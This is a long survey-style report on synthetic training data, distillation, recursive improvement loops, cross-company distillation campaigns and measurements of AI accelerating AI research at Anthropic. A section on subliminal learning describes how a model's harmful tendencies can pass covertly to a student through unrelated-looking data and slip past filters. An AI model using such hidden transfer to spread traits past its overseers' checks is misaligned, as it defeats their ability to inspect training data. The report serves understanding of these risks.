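| Correct answers to the same number of puzzles | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

The chain's advantage over direct teaching grows from 1.5 points to 2.1 and then 4.1. Each student in the chain is larger than the last, so the gains come partly from pretraining outside the loop, even though the pattern looks like a loop with r above 1. The filter also had to be trained on correctly labelled puzzles.

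Most of the gain comes from the choice of puzzles, so the last row doesn't show that the weak model's answers are better than the correct ones. The filter chose easier puzzles, and about 95% of the answers it kept were right. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but substituted the official answers, the 14B student still scored 43.6. With OLMo models instead of Qwen models, the largest student reached only 41.5, compared with 54.5 with correct answers.

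Selecting among a teacher's many attempts gives a student better answers to learn from than a single attempt does. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems on one attempt, 86.7% by majority vote among many attempts, and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A student that learned the majority answers perfectly would beat R1's single attempts by about 7 points. Lee and Liang's self-checked training uses the same idea. Strict checking helped most when the model made many attempts at each question, and with few attempts it could leave too few answers to train on.

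A model can also teach itself if the teacher copy gets outside information that the student copy doesn't, such as the worked solution. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) reports that this beat RL on competition mathematics and used tokens almost eight times more efficiently, as long as the model wasn't too small. However, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that it worsened the performance of five models that reason at length, by up to 17% in relative terms.

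Finally, a student can learn from several specialists. Lambert describes developers training separate teachers for areas such as mathematics and code, then distilling them all into one model, which may be better overall than any of its teachers. A student can also beat a single teacher. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports an 8B student that averaged 76.1% on six tests, against 73.8% for its 30B teacher. Standard on-policy distillation left the same student about 8 points below the teacher, so the improvement came from the new training method. The teacher's size also overstates its advantage, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

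### What transfers badly

Early attempts at distillation from text often copied style more than ability. According to a summary by the blogger dblalock, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that student models learned the form of a stronger model's answers well enough to score misleadingly well on several evaluations, but gained little real capability. This makes sense if the student sees only the finished answers, which show the teacher's confident tone but leave out most of the reasoning that made them right.

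R1's students also trained on its reasoning, which probably explains much of why they did so much better. Lambert notes that companies have since stopped showing their closed models' full reasoning, so developers increasingly use open models as teachers.

A small model can learn a way of reasoning more easily than it can store knowledge. DeepSeek stressed that its smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on AIME 2024 by 28.9% to 9.3%. But the same model lost to GPT-4o on GPQA's science questions (33.8% to 49.9%) and on LiveCodeBench (16.9% to 32.9%). Scores on competition mathematics therefore overstate how much a small student has learned.

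Distillation can also remove skills. Li and colleagues took a 1.5B model that had improved through RL and distilled it towards its own earlier version, and it lost almost exactly what RL had added. When they used a 7B teacher that scored slightly higher than the student, the student still got worse by about the same amount. Distillation moves the student towards the teacher's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is better.

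On-policy distillation may also work less well for long tasks, such as those that take agents hours. Li and colleagues cut off the student's answers at different lengths and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000, because by then the teacher was working from text unlike anything it would have written.

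Students also inherit their teachers' mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested 30 pairs of particle-physics classifiers. In all 30, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's errors than the same network trained without a teacher. The distilled student still made fewer errors overall, because distillation removed many more errors than it added.

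### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that student models can acquire a teacher's traits from data that appear unrelated to those traits. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They trained a copy of the original model on these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

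A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small parameter changes into output changes for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*δ, and a gradient step that reduces this difference moves the student's parameters in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between that step and δ is |*J*δ|², which can't be negative, so a small step of training on the teacher's output never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input. The argument no longer holds if the two models start from different parameters.

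This could help explain why Alemohammad and colleagues' small Qwen model gained most from its own near-random text. It is also a problem for any loop that relies on filtering, because a verifier can remove wrong answers but not a trait carried by correct ones. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a more visible version, in which a teacher that received written feedback on a student's work also passed on preferences that the feedback had not called for. Pretraining each new model from scratch would largely prevent the hidden transfer, but repeatedly fine-tuning the same base model would not.

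### Amplifying, then distilling

Distilling a skill into a smaller model reduces the compute needed to use it. The 32B student has about a twentieth as many parameters as R1, so far more people can run it. But R1 is still the best model. Distillation can be part of a loop that improves the best model only if something else first produces a better teacher.

1. Start with a model.
2. Amplify it, meaning make it perform better than it does in a single attempt, by means of search, many checked attempts, RL or a larger training run.
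3. Distill the amplified performance into the same model or a new one.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

AlphaZero worked this way. Before each move it searched through many possible continuations, and its network then trained to choose the move the search had chosen, without searching. DeepSeek used RL for the amplification step, which raised its large base model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. Distillation then gave smaller models a similar skill, but DeepSeek did not use those models to build a better R1.

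Whether the loop keeps going depends on whether amplification adds as much in the second round. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set 30% of the time. With eight attempts and a perfect verifier, it solves 94%. If distillation captures all of that, the next round can add at most 6 points, so r is below 0.1. Another large gain requires harder problems. If the new model solves each problem in a harder set 5% of the time, eight checked attempts solve 34% of them. Costello and colleagues ran a simple loop of this kind with an answer key on a fixed set of problems, and most of the gain came in the first round.

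dblalock is more optimistic, and suggests that generating training data "could be the tightest positive feedback loop in machine learning", since better models both produce more good samples and recognise them more reliably. His argument is that filtering adds the value, and generation only supplies candidates. A commenter on the post replied that gains will shrink once the model has absorbed the knowledge built into the filters.

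A larger training run is the amplifier most relevant to frontier developers, who often have only a weaker, older model as a teacher. Lu and Liu's results suggest that the older model can still help. Trained on the same amount of text, a 3.8B model scored 42.2% on the standard tests and an 8B model scored 43.5%. Using the 3.8B model as a teacher raised the 8B model's score by about 0.8 points, a small relative gain of 1.8%. Across the three steps up in size, the relative gains from using the next-smaller model as a teacher were 0.7%, 0.1% and 1.8%, which are too erratic to tell whether the gain grows with size.

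## Synthetic data and distillation in released models

Developers of released models already use older models to help train newer ones. The Chinese company Alibaba gives one of the fullest accounts of this in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which covers a family of open models from 2025.

### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3

Earlier Qwen models helped at almost every stage of Qwen3's training, and the largest Qwen3 models then taught the smaller ones.

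| Job | Model that did it |
|---|---|
| Extracting text from PDF documents | Qwen2.5-VL |
| Cleaning up the extracted text | Qwen2.5 |
| Writing textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen2.5-Coder |
| Discarding unsuitable reasoning problems | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| Writing the first reasoning examples | QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model |
| Scoring some answers during RL | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
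| Teaching the smaller Qwen3 models | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B |

Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens and reports that Qwen2.5 models wrote "trillions" of them. That means at least 2 trillion, or about 6% of the total, and the real share could be several times higher. Text from PDFs added trillions more, but those documents already existed.

The reasoning problems came with verified answers or test cases, and human annotators still checked the responses whenever QwQ-32B kept failing a problem. The reinforcement learning stage for reasoning used only 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. The largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

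Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 models perform about as well as Qwen2.5 models roughly twice their size. For example, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 58.1. On MMLU, the older model scored higher, 86.1 to 83.6.

Qwen2.5 helped to train a better successor, Qwen3, but it's hard to say how much of the improvement it caused, because Alibaba also made other changes. It doubled the pretraining tokens, went from 29 languages to 119, changed the network's design and labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject and quality. Isolating the older models' contribution would require training a second Qwen3 without them. Even that would measure only one gain, which isn't enough to calculate r.

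Meta did this before Alibaba. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company used Llama 3.0 to generate training data for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

### Model-written text in pretraining

Other companies have since used Qwen3 to write training text. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the American chipmaker Nvidia used Qwen3-30B-A3B for all its rephrasing of web pages. Nvidia had previously rephrased only the best pages, and extending this to pages one grade lower produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Nvidia also used Qwen3 to translate foreign-language pages into English, but found after training had started that its quality filters were giving high scores to uninformative translations, such as advertisements and everyday conversations.

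Nvidia publishes many of its synthetic collections, and other developers train on them. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on an Nvidia collection that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models helped to write. Under the collection's terms, parts of the Qwen and DeepSeek licences apply to any distributed model trained on it. The model in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gets at least 16% of its training tokens from Nvidia's synthetic collections and trains on some of those collections five or six times. This resembles the situation Vu and colleagues analysed, in which models that train on one another's output grow more alike.

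The company Arcee has disclosed one of the largest amounts of synthetic training data. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee's contractor DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion of code. Arcee prepared two training mixtures, of 10 trillion and 20 trillion tokens. If the larger one included all the synthetic tokens, they made up about 40% of it.

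DeepSeek, by contrast, removes some machine-written text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes filtering mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. This doesn't conflict with what Nvidia and Arcee do, because text that a developer rephrases from chosen pages has a human source and goes through some checks, while a program-generated web page may have neither.

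### What rephrased text adds

Most technical reports don't isolate the effect of synthetic text, because frontier developers rarely train a second full-size model for comparison. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI made the comparison with smaller models. It trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of 60% web text and 40% synthetic text, and tested them on 14 standard benchmarks. The 8B model averaged 63.7%, against 56.6% for the same model trained only on ordinary web text. After 23 billion training tokens, it matched the score that the web-only model reached after 180 billion.

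DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has an interest in reporting a large number. The comparison also favors its method, because the company rephrased carefully selected pages and compared them with very lightly filtered web text. A set of smaller experiments is more informative. Each 1B model trained on 20 billion tokens. Usually about half of these were the same 10 billion tokens of good human text, and the other half varied between models.

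| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same human text again | 45.5% |
| New human text | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the human text | 46.2% |
| A model's summaries of the human text | 46.7% |
| A model's rephrasings of the human text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Rephrasing therefore added 3.7 points over repeating the text and even beat new human text. Style is probably part of the reason. DatologyAI estimates that less than 3% of web text is conversational, yet people mostly use models by asking questions, so rewriting a page as questions and answers makes the training text more like actual use. Continuations were much less useful. They matched new human text, but the model that wrote them had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge from elsewhere.

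DatologyAI also found that rephrasing models larger than 3 billion parameters produced only slightly better training text, and that a model's general quality didn't predict how well it rephrased. This agrees with Kotha and colleagues' result and further weakens the case for recursive improvement through rephrasing.

Data aimed at a weak subject can have a larger effect. Nvidia reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that adding synthetic legal data to the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano raised its average score on a stand-in for LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, from 64.6 to 74.7. The added data probably caused the gain, since that was what changed. But Nvidia designed the data to improve legal skills, so we can't infer much about other subjects from this result.

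Adding more of the same data seems to help less each time. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia translated English documents into Indian languages and mixed them with natural text in those languages. Making this mixture 10% of the tokens in a further round of pretraining produced large gains. Larger shares helped more, but each increase added less.

### After pretraining

Model-written data is used most extensively in the later stages of training. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert describes models writing prompts, answering them, judging the answers and verifying results for RL. He estimates that a human judgement about which of two replies is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's costs less than one cent. Well-known open collections of such data grew from about 10 million tokens in 2023 to about 10 billion in 2025. However,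 leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert thinks people are heavily involved in starting each new capability before synthetic data scales it up.

DeepSeek-V4 shows how a company can distill from its own models. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each with fine-tuning and then RL. It then distilled them into a single model by on-policy distillation, which replaced a mixed RL stage in its previous recipe. For tasks that a program can't check, the model also graded its own attempts against written criteria, and RL trained it to grade better. DeepSeek says this needed only a small set of human annotations. Those annotations and the criteria bring outside information into the grading.

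Developers are also automating the creation of practice tasks for agents. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026) starts from the name of a field, such as flight booking, and builds a working software environment with checked tasks. It draws a graph that links two tools when one needs something the other returns. For example, a booking tool might need the flight number that a search tool finds. Each task is a path through the graph, so no task can call for a tool that doesn't exist. The data goes into a late stage of pretraining.

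This could eventually ease the shortage of experts that McIntyre described, but a valid sequence of steps is easier to generate than a realistic job. A model in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) scored 60 on Tau²-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service, after training only on simulated tool use. The size of the gain is unknown without a score from before that training.

Developers at the frontier have no stronger model to copy, so some use the same model, given a hint, as the teacher. Lambert describes how the coding company Cursor trained Composer 2.5, which it built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. A judge looks for common bugs in the model's attempts and inserts a hint where it finds one. Training then moves the model towards what it would have written with the hint, so it learns to avoid the bug without the hint. This teaches the model what the judge knows about bugs, and it could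 stop helping once the model no longer makes the mistakes the judge looks for.

### What companies spend on data

Outside estimates of spending are rough. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on compute. It also cites guesses that about 20% of compute goes to generating data, which would be $4 billion a year for a company that spends $20 billion on compute. Research that Transformer mentions found that companies use most of their research compute to produce data and run internal experiments, rather than for final training runs.

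Rephrasing probably accounts for little of this. Generating a token takes roughly 2 arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, and training on one takes about 6. A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, like Qwen3-30B-A3B, would need about 5 × 10²² operations to write 8 trillion tokens, or 10²³ if it also read source text of the same length. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion parameters in use and 33 trillion tokens, took about 10²⁵. Rephrasing on Arcee's scale would take about 1% as many. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so the true figure may be several times higher, but still small. If the 20% guess is right, most of it probably goes to large models that write long chains of reasoning and make many attempts at hard problems.

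Spending on this scale is good evidence that companies find generated data worthwhile. It doesn't show that the return is rising, because a company would also spend more if further improvements became harder to get.

### Distillation between companies

A company can save much of this cost by training on a competitor's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

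| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, coding, computer use |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce reasoning examples in bulk. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' output, according to Just Security.

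On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

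Some details in the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the listed models came out after both, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain some of the entries, but most of the listed models came out too late to explain how good the original R1 was.

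Ten billion tokens would be 0.03% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining text, so distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. But it could matter a great deal in the later stages of training, because it is as much text as the largest open collection on Lambert's list, a general reasoning set with 1.2 million prompts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' allegation that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning.

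When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November. Their defense of the technique has merit, since Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and widely used, and Nvidia trains on text by Chinese models. The dispute is mostly about permission. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

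Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which are useful because they don't rely on an American company's claims. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers make it very likely that the practice is routine, whether or not each accusation is true.

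### The gap between leaders and followers

In February 2024, more than a dozen people in the industry said China was at least a year behind the United States in generative AI, and the investor Jenny Xiao put the gap at two to three years, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. In 2026, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was about 3 to 6 months behind the best models at reasoning. The comparison is loose because the 2024 figures are opinions and the 2026 figure is DeepSeek's interpretation of its own test results, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

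Sources disagree about why the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the three agencies also credit distillation with narrowing the gap and cutting costs. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the explanation they give. Anthropic, for example, supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is.

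DeepSeek-V4 supports the second view to some extent. DeepSeek pretrained it on its own collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, and a new design lets V4-Pro process very long inputs with 27% of the compute per token that its predecessor needed. A lab can't get either of these by copying answers. But DeepSeek's own experiments with R1 showed that distilled reasoning can improve a smaller model much more than RL alone, so the American view is plausible. The size of the gap can't settle the dispute, since a follower could stay four months behind either by copying answers or by learning quickly from published research. Settling it would require comparing two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with American output and one without any, and nobody has published that comparison.

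Distillation could let a follower catch up quickly without accelerating anyone's progress. Suppose the leader's score rises by 10 points each generation, and the follower starts 30 points behind and closes half the remaining gap after each of the leader's releases.

| Generation | Leader | Follower | Follower's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 70 | | 30 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
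| 2 | 120 | 105 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 130 | 117.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 140 | 128.75 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

The follower at first improves twice as fast as the leader, which could look like an AI improving itself. But its gains shrink towards the leader's 10 points, and it ends up one generation behind, or four months if the leader releases a new generation every four months.

Followers can still get ahead on some tasks. DeepSeek reports that V4 beats Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long inputs, where its new design should help most. V4 was still behind on broad knowledge and the hardest reasoning. This fits the distillation experiments, in which a student usually exceeds its teacher only when it has another source of skill.

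The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers similarly warned that relying too heavily on their own method, distillation, could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by the companies they copy.

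## Measurements of AI speeding up AI development inside laboratories

Alibaba used older models to train Qwen3, but nobody outside the company can tell how much this sped up its progress. Measuring that would take a laboratory's own records, including test scores for models it never released. Anthropic gave METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, access to such records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated and how much of the acceleration comes from using AI in research.

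### METR's estimate

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the estimate and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Its staff saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, surveys and Anthropic's own analyses.

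By one estimate, Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
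| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |

Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, so the difference doesn't show further acceleration.

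The 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Much of the estimate depends on how fast Anthropic was actually progressing in 2024 and 2025.

The index also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. This is a serious limit, because reinforcement learning (RL) works best on gradable tasks. A laboratory that got much better at building RL environments would climb quickly on such an index, even if its models' ability to run a shop improved no faster than before.

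### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's progress now runs at 2 times the old rate, it has gained 1 times the old rate in speed. AI supplies 0.8 of that gain, so without AI progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than the headline figure.

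In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR's October estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup is compatible with that statement. Even so, METR judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

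The main challenge to the 80% concerns a different kind of compute. Ruling out the compute used for training runs does not rule out the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas on. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

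software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. The exponents mean that adding labour alone has diminishing returns, because people and AI agents end up waiting for chips.

| Increase in research labour | Software progress if experiment compute stays the same | Software progress if experiment compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.5× | 2× |
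| 3.5× | 2× | 3.5× |
| 4× | 2.1× | 4× |
| 12× | 3.9× | 12× |

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. He says his result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, AI deserves some of the credit for the resulting gains. But those gains don't show a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without outside help, because the chips cost money and somebody has to manufacture them.

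A change in training method is another possible cause. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability, which seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Their arrival can't fully explain METR's result, because METR's earlier period already includes most of a year of reasoning models. But developers may have needed until late 2025 to learn how to scale up the new kind of training, which would produce the same result on the index.

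### What the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed evidence and which findings depended on it. Anthropic says the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would be commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

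METR's staff saw records on data efficiency, pretraining and RL that could bear on how much of the speed-up comes from synthetic data or distillation, but the published findings don't break down the gains by source. METR describes people working with AI assistance. A researcher who asks Claude to debug a training run and a pipeline in which Claude writes a trillion tokens of training text could both count as AI speeding up research. Debugging help makes the researcher faster, but only the pipeline is an example of the recursive self-improvement that synthetic data is supposed to show.

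METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, compute or algorithmic ideas would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This is only indirect evidence about synthetic data. If human text is running short, as Villalobos and colleagues predicted, Anthropic seems to have found a way around the shortage, and model-written data is an obvious candidate. But METR also said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in its assessment.

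Seeing all the evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### Code and self-reports

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that, by May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its method misses some of Claude's code and counts automatically generated files as not written by Claude.

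In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the extra work also helps customers but has little to do with building the next model. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

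Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is code^*a* × (other work)^(1 − *a*), where *a* is the weight of code in research. Eight times the code doubles output when *a* is one third, since 8^(1/3) is 2. It is debatable whether *a* is that large for someone whose main problem is deciding what to try, and whether the new code is as concise as the old. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with him.

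Staff surveys give larger numbers but are less reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at about 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In Greenblatt's equation, a 12-fold increase in labour would make software progress 3.9 times as fast, even with no extra chips for experiments. METR estimates a speedup of about 2x for all progress.

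METR called the 12-fold figure very weak evidence because it came from informal, low-effort polls. Before the study, in May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent on it, or to stop including such surveys.

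We have good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 trial, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Developers now have better tools, and METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds them up more than it did then. But METR couldn't measure by how much when it tried to repeat the trial. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

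Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds in its engineers' coding sessions. When the task was of the most open-ended kind, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. A Claude model judges whether each session succeeded, and the mix of tasks changes over time, so the rise in the rate is more informative than the rate itself.

### Agents that do research

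The amount of code produced is weak evidence about research, and the most useful evidence comes from experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

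Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a real-world speed-up, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The comparison between models is still valid, and the improvement over 11 months is very large. But each model starts from the same code, so the test shows only that newer models are better at improving a training program. It doesn't show that earlier models' improvements helped make later models better at this task.

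In another experiment, Claude-powered agents worked on Burns and colleagues' problem of training a strong model on labels from a weak one. The score was again the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers. Two people recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

That is about $22 an hour, which is cheap for research. The comparison isn't exact, because two people working ordinary hours for a week would put in perhaps 80 to 100 hours in total. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This matters a lot for self-improvement, because a method that works only on small models can't improve the agents that found it.

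Models' ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5's step won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's won 64% of the time in April 2026.

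The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so there was plenty of room to do better. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision were one kind or the other, a model with these rates would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were bad, and Anthropic's researchers presumably do better than that. This calculation is rough, because many decisions are neither good nor bad and some comparisons may be close to ties, but it suggests that models were still clearly behind people at directing research in the spring of 2026.

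Anthropic has also estimated that Claude leads 26% of its research. That figure depends on how the company distinguishes leading a project from assisting with one. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### A system that rewrites its own instructions

Improving a model by training it is expensive, so some researchers let an agent improve the material around the model instead. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Recursa*, describe a system from Alibaba that keeps a store of instructions, reusable procedures and notes on past failures. It begins by reading a new field's documents, summarising them with links back to the sources and setting itself practice tasks. It then repeats four steps:

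1. Copies of the model attempt a set of training tasks with the current store.
2. Another copy reads the failures and the feedback, and looks for the cause.
3. It edits the instructions and procedures.
4. It tries the failed tasks again along with some that had passed, and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without breaking anything.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, where good answers require knowing what is in a collection of documents and applying it correctly. The share of unseen tasks on which the answer passed every check rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash. No person or stronger model wrote the edits.

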